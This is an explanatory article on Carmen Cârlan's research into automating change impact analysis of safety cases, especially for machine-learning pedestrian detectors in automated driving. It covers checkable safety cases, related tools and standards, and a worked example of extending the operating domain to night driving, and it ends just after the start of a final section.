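# Carmen Cârlan's work on how changes to machine-learning components affect safety arguments

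## Why a change can invalidate a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated operating context. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) lists standards for railways, nuclear plants, military aircraft and cars that require or recommend one. The case describes the system as it was when engineers wrote it. If they later change the software, the data or the place of use, parts of the case may stop being true. Finding out which parts is called change impact analysis. Carmen Cârlan, a safety researcher who did much of this work at the Munich institute fortiss, has tried in a series of papers to automate part of this analysis, most recently for components built with machine learning.

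### A small argument about pedestrian detection

An automated driving system has to find people in camera images, usually with a neural network. Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, describes two ways such a detector can cause harm. It can miss a pedestrian, whom the car may then hit, or it can report a pedestrian who does not exist (a "ghost object"), and the car may brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision.

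A safety argument is the chain of claims inside the safety case that links the evidence to the top-level safety claim. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a graphical notation with a fixed set of elements. Goals are claims. Strategies explain how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, solutions point to the evidence, and context elements state the conditions under which all of this holds. (There are also symbols for assumptions and justifications.) A toy argument for the pedestrian detector could look like this:

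| Label | GSN element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The pedestrian detector is acceptably safe within C1 |
| C1 | Context | City streets, daylight, no snow |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue separately over missed pedestrians and ghost objects |
| G2 | Goal | The detector misses few enough pedestrians |
| G3 | Goal | The detector reports few enough ghost objects |
| E1 | Solution (evidence) | Miss rate measured on test images |
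| E2 | Solution (evidence) | Ghost-object rate measured on test images |

C1 is a very short statement of an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions (such as roads, weather and light) in which the developers intend an automated driving system to work. Gauerhof gives two reasons for writing an ODD down. It narrows the range of inputs that the component must handle (the input space), and it records assumptions about those inputs that would otherwise go unstated.

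Now suppose the manufacturer also wants to sell the car for night driving. The network has not changed, and E1 is still an accurate record of the test. But the test images show daylight, so the miss rate no longer supports a claim about a detector that must also work in the dark.

### What the standards require after a change

The most relevant standards for this example are ISO 26262 and UL 4600. ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. UL 4600 covers products that operate without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), and it centres the evaluation on the safety case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) rates ISO 26262 as insufficient for the higher levels of driving automation and presents UL 4600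 and ISO 5083 as complements that close the gap.

ISO 26262 and UL 4600 both require engineers to analyse how a change affects the safety case and then update the case to match. ISO 26262 treats the safety case as one of many work products, which are the documents and models that safety engineering produces, such as hazard lists, requirements lists and test reports. Cârlan and colleagues explain that engineers must follow this process when a work product changes. UL 4600 requires it after any change in the system's design or its intended operating environment, which includes the move to night driving. ISO's *Road vehicles*, the eighth part of ISO 26262, divides change management into a change request, its analysis, its evaluation, and then the implementation and documentation of the change.

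Neither standard contains a technique for doing the analysis. For *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (2016), de la Vara, Borg and colleagues collected 97 valid responses from practitioners in 28 countries and 16 application domains. Respondents had most often done the analysis fully manually, and their most frequent complaint was insufficient tool support. They also write that inadequate impact analysis has led to accidents and near-accidents in practically every domain, with the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as the classic case.

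The work is also slow. Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, cite an earlier study in which engineers spent 50 to 100 hours a year on it. Those engineers found it easier to work out how a change affected source code than how it affected requirements, specifications and test cases, which a safety case relies on heavily.

### Direct hits and ripple effects

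Most later methods derive from Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001). Drawing on the literature and on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, they split maintenance into two phases. In the damage phase, the engineer finds out what a change has broken, and in the recovery phase, the engineer repairs it. A repair can do new damage elsewhere, so one change may need several rounds.

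The damage phase distinguishes elements that a change affects directly from elements that it reaches through what Kelly and McDermid call a "ripple effect". The directly affected elements are always at the edge of the argument and can be requirements, pieces of evidence or context elements. The damage then spreads along the links of the GSN diagram. If someone discovers mislabelled test images, for example, the discovery directly affects E1. G2 relies on E1, S1 relies on G2, and G1 relies on S1, so all three are in doubt.

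A change to a context element affects more of the argument, because every goal, strategy and solution below the element inherits it. A change to C1 therefore casts doubt on G1 and everything beneath it, which in the toy argument is every element in the table.

The paper's second distinction is between elements of the safety case that a change potentially affects and those it actually affects. The rules mark potentially affected elements, but only some of these turn out to be actually affected. The others are false positives, which the analysis flags although they still hold.

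Kelly and McDermid illustrate the difference with a nuclear reactor's trip system, which has to respond in under 5 seconds. Two independent lines of evidence support that claim. Static analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in timing tests was 2.4 seconds. If someone then finds a flaw in the analysis tool, it casts doubt directly on the analysis results, and indirectly on the 2.7-second claim and the 5-second claim above it. The 5-second claim still holds, because the tests support it with a wide margin. The engineer could accept the weaker argument, though Kelly and McDermid think it better to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new figure were 2.9 seconds, the engineer would restate the 2.7-second claim and update the evidence element to refer to the new results, but leave the 5-second claim unchanged.

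A tool that uses only the links in the diagram cannot make that judgement. Kelly and McDermid call their approach pessimistic and leave the safety engineer to dismiss the harmless cases, preferably with a written justification for each.

Erring in this direction makes sense because a missed element leaves a false claim in the safety case. Kokaly and colleagues built an automated analysis that they describe as sound, meaning it never misses an affected element. It sorts elements into those to revise, those to recheck and those to reuse unchanged. For instance, a goal that names a renamed software function needs revision, while a goal that is worded correctly but may no longer be true needs only a recheck. Soundness again leads to false positives, which take engineers time to check, so an analysis that flags nearly everything, as with C1 above, saves them very little work.

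Assuming the worst about the links in the diagram also doesn't account for links that are missing from it. E1 and E2 may well come from the same test images, so the labelling errors would damage both, but no line in the argument connects them. Kelly and McDermid list such dependencies between pieces of evidence as a limitation of their method and suggest recording them in a separate model. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) proposed a simple remedy for part of the problem in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*. Each item of evidence carries a list of the inputs that produced it, with version numbers, so that a tool can flag any evidence made from an old version. They had not yet implemented the idea. Flagged evidence may also still be valid, because the version numbers show only that it was made from an old input.

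### What machine learning adds

All of this assumes that someone can tell what depends on what. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a safety requirement through the design to the code that implements it, and trace a changed line back to the requirement. A trained network has no lines of code that correspond to the requirement to detect pedestrians. Gauerhof identifies this missing traceability as a distinct problem and proposes compensating with explicit links between the other development artefacts.

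ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component's behaviour completely and check each refinement against that specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that machine learning replaces the specification with a training set, which is necessarily incomplete. It is hard to see how anyone could do much better for pedestrians, because engineers can write partial rules (the paper's example is that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall), but nobody has a full set of rules for what a pedestrian looks like.

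Training is also unstable. The usual algorithms may settle on any of several good parameter settings, so retraining on the same data can produce a different network. New data may change the result again. Two such networks may behave alike but differ greatly in structure, which, according to Salay and colleagues, makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. *Transfer Assurance* concludes that, because engineers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the development data affects a model, current practice would require a full assessment of the retrained model and a new safety case.

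*The missing link* (2021) gives reasons to expect frequent retraining of perception components. Developers find useful new training samples, the world changes so that old samples no longer represent it well, and some development methods need several rounds of training. Every round that affects the safety case costs money. A pessimistic analysis of a change to conventional software wastes some of an engineer's time, but for a component that changes this often, it could mean redoing the safety case repeatedly.

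### The 2021 review of existing methods

Cârlan and colleagues wanted to find out how much help was available for maintaining safety cases, so they carried out what they believed to be the first systematic literature review of the subject, covering publications from 2000 to the end of 2020. They started from an existing survey of safety case tools, went through the proceedings of ten conferences by hand, ran a keyword search over six databases and then followed up references. They excluded work without peer review and work on other kinds of assurance case, such as security cases. This left 65 papers describing 26 approaches.

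They rated each approach on six criteria:

- whether it detects direct hits automatically
- whether it also follows the ripple effect
- whether it avoids false positives
- whether it puts a number on the impact
- whether it gives guidance on updating the safety case
- whether a tool exists

They also recorded which of ten kinds of change each approach can handle, from a deleted document to a modified operating environment.

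Of the 26 approaches in the review, 15 detect only the direct effects of a change and miss the ripple effect, which Kelly and McDermid had described two decades earlier. Three more avoid the analysis by regenerating the affected part of the safety case from templates. The review's table marks 17 approaches as prone to false positives.

Only 2 of the 26 approaches quantify the impact of a change. One of them, dynamic safety cases, proposes to calculate how a change affects confidence in the argument, but its publications give no implementation details. The other is SANESAM (Sensitivity ANalysis for Enabling Safety Argument Maintenance), which Omar Jaradat and Iain Bate published in 2017. SANESAM expresses every system change as a change in the failure rates of hardware components and then computes the effect on the system's failure probability. The reviewers rate it as accurate. But because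 it only handles hardware failures, it can't be used for a neural network, whose mistakes do not come from a part wearing out.

There is little guidance for the second phase, the update itself. According to the review's text, nine approaches offer none. Its table shows ten, but one of these is MMINT-A, a tool that, according to the text, suggests new claims when engineers add an element to the system. Where guidance exists, it is often only to verify again after a change in requirements or design. Seven approaches advise this, but none of them explains what to do if the new results are negative.

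The rating "free of false positives" deserves some caution. The table lists only three approaches that both follow the ripple effect and avoid false positives: dynamic safety cases, SANESAM, and the method in *Checkable Safety Cases* (Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues, 2020). The reviewers Cârlan and Gallina co-wrote that paper, although the table also rates an earlier tool that Cârlan co-developed as prone to false positives. The reviewers based their ratings on publications rather than on running the 26 tools on the same set of changes, and they concede that their reading may be unreliable where a publication gave little information. Until someone measures false positives, the rating is best taken as the developers' description of their method.

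The most important gap for machine learning is in handling changes to contextual assumptions. The reviewers knew of no approach that does this, so an engineer has to check by hand every part of the argument that depends on the changed assumption. They do credit one platform, AMASS, with updating a component's formal contracts when such assumptions change, so the gap may be slightly narrower than they suggest. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) still describes the search for compromised parts of an informal case as laborious and error-prone. Extending the pedestrian detector's ODD from day to night changes a contextual assumption. Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022) set out to analyse such changes in the input space in *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*.

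## Making safety arguments that software can check

Two years earlier, Cârlan had worked on a more basic obstacle. Engineers write the claims in a safety case as free text. Software treats a claim such as "the risk from hazard H1 is acceptably low" as a string of characters, so someone has to reread the argument whenever the hazards list changes. In *Checkable Safety Cases*, Cârlan and colleagues proposed replacing some of these sentences with claims of fixed types, each linked to the engineering model it is about, so that software can test whether the two still agree. They call the result a checkable safety case. It can also contain free-text fragments, which an engineer still has to review by hand.

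### Typed claims and their links

The proposal assumes that engineers keep the list of hazards, the requirements and the system architecture as structured models rather than text documents. Each hazard is a record with an identifier, a description and risk ratings. Each safety requirement is a record with a field that traces it to the hazards or higher-level requirements it came from.

Cârlan and colleagues add new types of element to GSN. A "Hazard Mitigation" goal claims that the system reduces the risk from one hazard, and it always links to that hazard's record. An "Argument over Hazards" strategy links to the whole list of hazards, and only goals about individual hazards may support it. Since the type fixes what a claim means, the tool's developers can decide in advance which changes to the linked record matter. For example, if someone deletes a hazard, its goal no longer refers to an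 existing hazard, and if someone adds one, the argument needs another goal.

The paper states such rules exactly by using a formal version of GSN from Denney and Pai. In this version, an argument is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path leads from a node back to itself. This rules out circular reasoning. Every node has one of the usual GSN types. The top node must be a goal, and only goals and strategies can have outgoing arrows. A goal cannot point directly to another goal, and a strategy cannot point directly to evidence or to another strategy. The toy argument about pedestrian detection follows all of these rules. A checkable safety case keeps the graph but has more node types, and its nodes have an extra attribute for the link.

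One of the checks asks whether the argument covers every requirement. Take a strategy *s* with a link to a requirements list *R*. In slightly simplified notation, the check is:

∀ r ∈ R, ∃ g : type(g) = RequirementSatisfaction ∧ s → g ∧ link(g) = r

In words, for every requirement in the list, a goal directly below the strategy claims that the system satisfies that requirement. Software can test this without interpreting the wording of any requirement. But the check only establishes that the goal exists, so a goal with no evidence below it would pass.

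The paper lists seven general criteria from which its authors derive checks like this one:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Reference existence | Do the model elements that the argument refers to still exist? |
| Trace correctness | Do the links in the argument match the tracing links between requirements? |
| Argument completeness | Does the argument cover every hazard and requirement? |
| Refinement correctness | Does the design still satisfy the requirements after a change to either? |
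| Correct ASIL decomposition | Have engineers divided the safety ratings according to ISO 26262? |
| ODD assumptions validity | Does the system still work safely if the ODD changes? |
| Up-to-date evidence | Does the evidence describe the current system and operating context? |

### Three changes to an intersection system

The paper's worked example is a system that drives a car through urban intersections. The driver indicates an exit, the system steers and controls the speed until the car has left the intersection, and then it prompts the driver to take over. It uses lidar, radar and cameras on the car and can also receive data from sensors at "smart" intersections. One of its safety goals, SG02, is to detect vulnerable road users and the road layout, among other things. SG02 is rated ASIL D, the strictest of the four automotive safety integrity levels in ISO 26262.

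The argument's top goal links to SG02. Below it, a strategy links to the list of requirements that engineers derived from SG02, and each requirement has its own subgoal. The evidence for a subgoal can come from model checking, in which software searches the possible behaviours of a design model for violations of a requirement. Each piece of this evidence records whether the verification succeeded and whether the result is up to date.

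The first change deletes FSR02.3, which required the system to detect potholes and small objects that could disturb the car if it drove over them. The engineers removed this requirement because the detection hindered the system's performance. The tool then reports a broken link in the subgoal for FSR02.3. An engineer could clear the warning by deleting the subgoal too. The argument would match the requirements list again, but the car would no longer have to detect potholes, and none of the checks in the example tests whether the remaining requirements are enough to achieve SG02.

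Next, the engineers decide to use cameras for short-range sensing and add requirement FSR02.12. No subgoal refers to it, so the completeness check fails and the tool warns that the argument has a gap.

An addition also triggers two other checks. The first tests whether the new requirement traces back to SG02. Another requirement in the example, FSR01.1, does not, so it cannot contribute to an argument about SG02. The second tests whether the ratings still follow ASIL decomposition, the rule in ISO 26262 that lets engineers divide a strict rating among independent, redundant components with lower ratings. The intersection system divides ASIL D among three sensor components rated ASIL B.

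In the third change, an engineer rewords requirement FSR02.9, replacing the "medium range zone" around the car with the "long range zone". The two zones need different sensing capabilities, so a successful verification of the old requirement provides little evidence that the architecture meets the new one. The tool marks the results as outdated, and the engineer has to verify the architecture again.

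### How MMINT-A handles a change

Cârlan and colleagues compare their approach mainly with MMINT-A, a University of Toronto tool that implements the algorithm by Kokaly and colleagues. The developer's page, *MMINT-A*, lists impact assessment and checks on the form of the argument as the tool's two main features. The algorithm starts from a record of what engineers added, deleted or modified, and works out which other parts of the system could depend on those elements. It follows the trace links from all of them into the safety case, marks the parts it reaches, and then spreads the marks through the argument.

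Kokaly and colleagues demonstrate this on a car's power sliding door, which must not move when the car is travelling faster than 15 km/h. A control unit checks the speed, and a redundant switch separately cuts the power above the limit. When the designers remove the switch, the algorithm marks eight elements for revision (the four goals that mention the switch and their four pieces of evidence) and another four for rechecking. If the designers only renamed the switch, the basic algorithm would still mark the goals that mention it for both revision and rechecking, although a new name cannot make them false.

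Cârlan and colleagues consider this too conservative. In a checkable safety case, a warning appears only when a particular type of change affects a particular type of claim. The warning also identifies the problem, which helps the engineer fix it. If a changed rating breaks the ASIL decomposition, for example, the engineer knows to reconsider how the ratings are assigned.

The difference in precision is smaller than it appears from this comparison, because Kokaly and colleagues had already proposed a similar remedy in 2017, as one of six ways to make their algorithm more precise. An expert fills in a table showing which kinds of change each trace link is sensitive to, and the algorithm ignores other kinds for that link. Suppose the designers add "stuck" to the door's possible states, "open" and "closed". A goal about what happens when the door is open can stay as it is, but a goal about a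 door that is "not closed" needs revision. If the expert gets an entry wrong, the algorithm can miss an affected goal. Checkable safety cases rely on the same kind of judgement, but the developers make it once for each type of claim instead of once for each link.

Another of the six techniques links individual names inside a goal to the system model, so that an engineer revises only the affected words. In the sliding-door example, this reduces the estimated effort from 48 units to 28. Both figures rest on Kokaly and colleagues' assumption that a revision takes two units and a recheck takes one, not on measurements of engineers' work.

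The two approaches differ more clearly in how they handle additions. Kokaly and colleagues write that their algorithm cannot detect when a new component needs a new piece of argument. The completeness check detects when a new requirement, such as FSR02.12, needs one, and the later MMINT-A tool reportedly does the same for new system elements.

However, the checks cover only changes for which someone has written a rule. The tool gives no warning after any other change, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that the change caused no problems. Cârlan and colleagues suggest using MMINT-A in these cases. Combining the tools would be sensible, but it would bring back the false positives for those changes.

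The rules can also be wrong. In the paper's text, the trace check compares a new requirement with the one linked to the "Requirement Satisfaction" goal above the strategy, which in the example is SG02. The printed formula instead has a "Hazard Mitigation" goal in that position. A tool that followed the formula literally would never apply the check to the intersection example. This is probably a slip in the paper, but the same slip in a tool would be hard to notice, because the only sign would be a missing warning.

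The checks may also flag elements that a change does not affect, although the paper states that they identify only affected ones. Any edit to the claim of FSR02.9 makes its verification results outdated, so presumably even correcting a spelling mistake would. The paper lists determining which changes do not require a new verification as future work. In their 2021 review, Cârlan and colleagues make the same objection to other tools that use formal verification, since not every change to a system invalidates the evidence, but they do not apply it to their own tool.

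### FASTEN and FASTEN.Safe

The checks run in FASTEN.Safe, an open-source tool that Cârlan and Ratiu (2020) present as a way to experiment with such arguments. It extends FASTEN, a model-based engineering tool, to support safety cases. FASTEN.Safe checks whether an argument is well constructed and agrees with the system models. It can also start external verification tools to test some of the claims. In one demonstration, on a car's airbag, the editor displays an error because the argument has no goal for two of the listed hazards, H3 and H4.

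According to Cârlan's own page, *Experience in software and system engineering research and teaching*, the tool came out of CrESt, a German project on systems that often change their configuration and surroundings. A project poster by Cârlan and colleagues describes a second trial, on the safety case for a platoon of small rovers, but gives no results. The researchers added a hazard, deleted a safety goal and modified requirements.

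Development has continued since then. fortiss' page *Fasten* calls the tool a research prototype, with functions that range from validated in a laboratory to demonstrated in an industrially relevant environment. The FASTEN website describes running the checks in continuous integration pipelines, which automatically build and test each software change. Cârlan completed a doctoral thesis, *Checkable Safety Arguments*, at the Technical University of Munich in 2025, as listed in TUM's *Dissertations at the Chair for Software & Systems Engineering*.

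### Practical limits and changes of operating context

The 2020 paper names three obstacles to using the method in practice. First, the method needs a model of every work product, but companies often have only text documents, especially for older systems. The paper suggests research into generating models from these documents, though that step would be another place where errors could enter. Second, the checking software needs access to the models, but engineers tend to keep them in separate tools, some without an open interface. The paper points to an existing standard for exchanging data between tools. Third, a company may have to qualify the checking software, which means showing that engineers can trust its output in safety work.

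The paper's evidence is the intersection example, which shows what each warning looks like. The authors did not count missed or unnecessary warnings on a set of realistic changes, or compare the time engineers need with and without the tool, so they cannot say how much work the method saves.

Cârlan and her co-authors also leave the automated ODD check for later, although the validity of ODD assumptions is one of their seven criteria. They expect fast development cycles to permit only a limited set of changes, and they describe changes of operating context as usually undesirable because such changes affect the entire argument. This is a reasonable warning about the work involved, but it does not help a manufacturer who has already decided to sell the car for night driving.

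In November 2020, Cârlan and Gallina argued in *Enhancing State-of-the-art Safety Case Patterns to Support Change Impact Analysis* that connected cars and other collaborating systems will often have to work with new partners, and that each new partner changes the operating context. The paper extends safety case patterns, which are reusable argument templates with placeholders for the details of a system. The extended patterns refer to all the artefacts that the safety process generates, so that a later analysis can find everything a change might affect. They also let engineers specify which properties of the operating context they expect to change.

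Cârlan and Gallina tried the patterns by building a safety case for a simplified airbag system. Automated analysis of context changes was still a longer-term goal. The patterns also record only changes that someone has foreseen, so for the pedestrian detector, an engineer would have had to list lighting in advance as something that might change.

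## Tracing a change in inputs to data, requirements and arguments

The 2022 paper addresses automated analysis of context changes, which was still a longer-term goal in 2020. Cârlan wrote it at fortiss with Lydia Gauerhof of Robert Bosch, Barbara Gallina of Mälardalen University and Simon Burton of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. It covers only arguments that engineers had sufficient data to develop a machine-learning component.

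The work was part of KI Absicherung (roughly "assuring AI"), a German research project that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, Volkswagen led its 24 partners, the budget was €41 million, and the main result was an industry consensus on how to build a safety argument from evidence. The partners used pedestrian detection as their example, according to fortiss' *KI Absicherung*. Cârlan's page describes a project with the same aims, which planned to train and test pedestrian detectors mainly on synthetic images. Her work included identifying hazards, deriving safety requirements for the machine-learning component and constructing the system-level argument.

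### From a new condition to a recommendation

Cârlan and colleagues expect development to be iterative. Safety work uncovers previously unknown hazardous scenarios, and engineers respond by improving properties of the network such as its robustness. The safety argument must be updated after each change, which Cârlan and colleagues consider practical only if engineers can analyse the change efficiently.

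Their method starts from a change in the component's input space. It analyses how the change affects other work products, such as datasets and performance requirements, and then recommends to the safety engineer how to handle the effects. The analysis is both qualitative and quantitative. In the usual sense of those words, the qualitative part would identify what a change affects, and the quantitative part would measure by how much. The authors implemented the method in FASTEN and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector. (This account rests on the paper's abstract and a short passage in Gauerhof's thesis, neither of which goes into the algorithms or the results.)

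The example in Gauerhof's thesis is a pedestrian's pose. If testing shows that the detector often misses people who are bending down, the pose is a triggering condition, the safety standard ISO 21448's term for an environmental condition that leads the system to behave hazardously. Gauerhof recommends adding such a condition to the ODD once engineers have evaluated it. A safety expert then has to check how this addition affects the argument. The method guides the expert with annotations in the argument that record which information is sensitive to change.

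Such conditions can be hard to find. Gauerhof and her co-authors searched video sequences for errors that one pedestrian detector kept repeating, and looked for features shared by the sequences where those errors occurred. They identified ten categories of error. Night driving is an easier case, because the manufacturer knows about the change before making it.

### What sufficient data looks like

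The claim "the data are sufficient" is too vague to check. Gauerhof and colleagues made it one of six subgoals in an earlier safety case for pedestrian detection, meant to reduce the risk that a network learns the wrong features. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) then broke the claim down into 14 data requirements for a self-driving car in a UK town. The car drives in daylight and in varying weather, and has to stop if a pedestrian is on a crossing.

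The study first turns this into requirements for the detector. It must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away, place them within 50 centimetres of their true position, and miss each one in at most one in five video frames. The 50 metres come from a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking, which slows the car by roughly 20 km/h every second on a damp road. At that rate, though, the car would stop in three seconds and about 25 metres. Either the figure includes an unexplained margin, or the calculation ignores that the car slows down as it brakes.

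The distance also affects the data, because the images must show pedestrians at every distance up to the point where the car decides whether to stop. If the manufacturer extended the ODD to icy roads, the braking distance would increase, so the dataset would need images of pedestrians farther away as well as images of icy roads.

The 14 requirements fall under four properties: the data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Gauerhof and colleagues checked a public dataset, JAAD (Joint Attention for Autonomous Driving), against them. Some of their findings were:

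| Property | Requirement | Finding for JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Crossings are of types found on UK roads | Recorded in North America and Eastern Europe, with no pelican crossings (a British type with traffic lights) |
| Complete | Sufficient range of environmental conditions within the ODD | Includes rain and snow, but no fog or sunset |
| Complete | Sufficient range of distances from the crossing | Most pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres |
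| Accurate | Every pedestrian has a correct label | Little information on how anyone checked the labels |
| Balanced | Comparable numbers of samples for each relevant class and feature | Too little information on the numbers |

JAAD met some requirements, such as those on image format and camera position, but the study concludes that a public dataset like this is not sufficient for the scenario. For some gaps, the study suggests altering existing images or generating new ones, provided they look very close to real photographs. It suggests that new recordings in the UK would be a better way to cover the missing types of crossing.

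The description of a dataset can be unreliable. Gauerhof's thesis lists fog and night among the conditions in JAAD, but the 2020 study found no fog. This may be because the study refers to 25 videos of marked or signalised crossings out of JAAD's 346 clips. If so, a claim that the data cover fog would be true of JAAD as a whole but not of the part the argument needs.

The study also measured how often a detector trained on JAAD missed pedestrians. It used the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over different numbers of false detections per image. The rate was 29.03% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, but 46.78% for unobstructed pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall. Distant pedestrians look smaller, so the overall rate hides poor performance in the cases that matter most for stopping in time.

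In snow, the rate for unobstructed pedestrians in the smallest group was 39.30%, better than in the dataset as a whole. The images show snow lying on the ground but none falling, so this result does not show that snow is harmless. "Snow" was too broad a category for this test, and "night" could be too, since it includes both well-lit and dark streets.

These percentages don't show whether the detector passes, because the study sets no limit for the log-average miss rate. It does set a limit for missed frames, but the authors could not yet test it. Most of the completeness requirements specify a "sufficient range" without a number. Engineers can discuss whether a range is sufficient, but someone must decide how many samples are enough before software can calculate a shortfall.

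### Links between data and requirements

To find out which of these requirements a change affects, an engineer needs to know how the work products depend on each other. Gauerhof's thesis reprints a 2021 paper on this problem, which she wrote with four Bosch colleagues, also as part of KI Absicherung. They point out that different teams often create and maintain these work products. For instance, safety experts write the specification and machine-learning experts build the network. The teams pass on the requirements but might not pass on later changes and findings.

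The paper describes 14 kinds of work product in five areas, with seven links between the areas. One is a model of the input space, which extends the ODD with properties that matter for perception, such as sensor properties. The model can be an ontology, a structured description of concepts and their relations that software can process. *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications* demonstrates this approach by creating a synthetic test dataset.

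The table below lists the seven links. Its last column applies them to night driving, which is not an example from the paper.

| Link | What it connects | After adding night driving |
|---|---|---|
| System engineering to requirements | The ODD determines the requirements and the model of the input space | Add night to the model and review the requirements |
| Requirements to data | Specifications determine which images to collect and how to label them | Collect and label night images |
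| Requirements to design and training | Robustness requirements influence the training method and may call for a separate monitor | Decide whether the detector needs a monitor for very dark images |
| Requirements to testing | Requirements determine the test setup and the expected results | Decide how to test at night and what counts as a pass |
| Data to design and training | Engineers train the network on the development data | Retrain with night images if necessary |
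| Data to testing | Engineers evaluate the network on separate test data | Test on night images |
| Design and training to testing | Engineers test the trained network | Test any retrained network by day as well as at night |

Gauerhof and her colleagues want engineers to be able to follow these links in both directions. A poor test result may show that a requirement is unrealistic or that the data lack a certain kind of image. In that case, engineers trace the change from the test back to the requirements.

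They illustrate this with a study by Lyssenko and colleagues, who treated a missed pedestrian as more critical the closer the person is to the car. This needs a requirement that takes distance into account, so every pedestrian in the test data needs a distance label. Lyssenko and colleagues generated their images in the driving simulator CARLA, but its output did not separate individual pedestrians, so they had to do this themselves before assigning each one a distance. They also checked that the training and test sets had similar distributions of distances. If someone later changed the requirement, the data might no longer be usable, and without a recorded link between the two, the data team might not notice.

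The 2021 paper describes the links as a foundation for impact analysis but doesn't automate the analysis. It also assumes that a configuration management system records which versions of the work products belong together.

### An invented example: adding night driving

The toy argument about pedestrian detection can illustrate how a change moves along these links. The numbers are made up, and the simple calculation is not the algorithm from the 2022 paper.

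Context C1 originally limits the detector to daylight without snow. The engineers divide this input space into two light levels (bright and dim daylight) and two types of weather (clear and rainy), which gives four combinations. They require 1,000 test pedestrians for each combination and have exactly 4,000 in total. The detector misses 80 of them, or 2%, which is below the 3% limit.

A strategy now divides G2, the claim about missed pedestrians, into two new goals, both of which hold. G4 is that the test data include at least 1,000 pedestrians for every combination in C1. G5 is that the miss rate is at most 3% on average across the driving that C1 allows.

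Then the manufacturer adds night to C1. Three light levels and two types of weather now give six combinations, but the data cover only four, so G4 fails. The engineers find 120 pedestrians in old recordings of clear nights and none from rainy nights. They need 880 more for clear nights and 1,000 for rainy nights, or 1,880 in total. A useful recommendation would state the number for each combination, because 1,880 more pedestrians on clear nights would still leave no data for rainy nights.

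Suppose the detector is tested on the 120 night samples and misses 10 of them. Adding these to the daylight results gives 90 misses out of 4,120, or about 2.2%, which is below the limit. But this figure gives night driving too little weight, because night makes up only 3% of the test data and the manufacturer expects it to make up 20% of driving. At that share, and with a daylight miss rate of 2%, the overall rate stays within the limit only if the night rate is 7% or lower. Ten misses out of 120 are compatible with a true night rate anywhere from about 5% to 15%, if the samples are independent, so the sample is too small to confirm or refute G5.

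The engineers collect the missing samples. The detector now misses 160 of the 2,000 night pedestrians, or 8%. Weighted by the share of driving, the overall miss rate is:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%

This is above the limit, so G5 fails even though the data are now complete. An unweighted count of misses in the test would have given 240 out of 6,000, or 4%, because a third of the test pedestrians are night samples. The claim is about driving, so the engineers have to use the weighted figure.

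| Claim | Before the change | After adding night to C1 | After collecting 1,880 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| G4: the test data cover C1 | Holds (4 of 4) | Fails (4 of 6) | Holds (6 of 6) |
| G5: the miss rate is at most 3% | Holds (2%) | Lacks evidence | Fails (3.2%) |
| G2: few enough missed pedestrians | Holds | Lacks support | Fails |
| G3: few enough ghost objects | Holds | Lacks evidence | Depends on a new night test |
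| G1: acceptably safe within C1 | Holds | Lacks support | Fails |

Following the diagram's links alone would flag all five claims. Checking the numbers as well shows that G4 needs more data and that G5 later needs a better detector or a narrower ODD. It also shows that the ghost-object claim, G3, needs a separate test, because counting missed pedestrians does not measure how often the detector reports objects that do not exist.

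Retraining the network on night images might bring the night rate below 7%. It could also change the daylight rate, so the engineers would have to repeat the daylight tests before relying on G5 again. Alternatively, they could allow night driving only in clear weather, but would then have to recalculate the miss rate for that smaller ODD.

Meeting an average limit may not be enough either. With a night miss rate of 7%, the detector would average exactly 3% but still miss pedestrians 3.5 times as often at night as by day. Gauerhof argues in the thesis that average performance on one large dataset is not an appropriate basis for a safety argument without a specific analysis of the essential properties. Setting a separate limit for each combination would be one way to add such an analysis.

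### What the engineer still has to do

The 2022 method is semi-automated, and a safety engineer decides what to do about its recommendations. In Gauerhof's account, the safety expert also has to trace any further changes to the argument and check what else they affect. For example, if the engineer narrows the ODD in response to a failed claim, the input space changes again and the new change needs its own analysis.

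People also have to supply much of the information the analysis depends on. They must notice a new condition, decide that it belongs in the ODD, and record which parts of the argument are sensitive to it. If an annotation is missing, the analysis may be unable to detect that a claim depends on the condition. A checkable safety case has a similar limitation when a rule is missing.

Engineers also have to judge how finely to divide the input space. If the engineers in the example also wanted to cover five pedestrian poses, the six combinations would become 30, and at 1,000 samples each they would need 30,000 test pedestrians. Using fewer categories saves work but can hide a problem, as with the snow in JAAD. Synthetic images would make the larger number more practical, but the engineers would then have to show that results on them also apply to real images.

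The thresholds and estimates need their own justification. In the example, G5 fails because the manufacturer expects 20% of driving to be at night. If the true share were 15%, the overall miss rate would be 2.9% and the claim would hold. After the car is on sale, a detector that passed at 15% could exceed the limit if customers began to drive more at night, even if nobody had changed the network, the test data or the ODD.

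## Other ways to keep a machine-learning safety case valid

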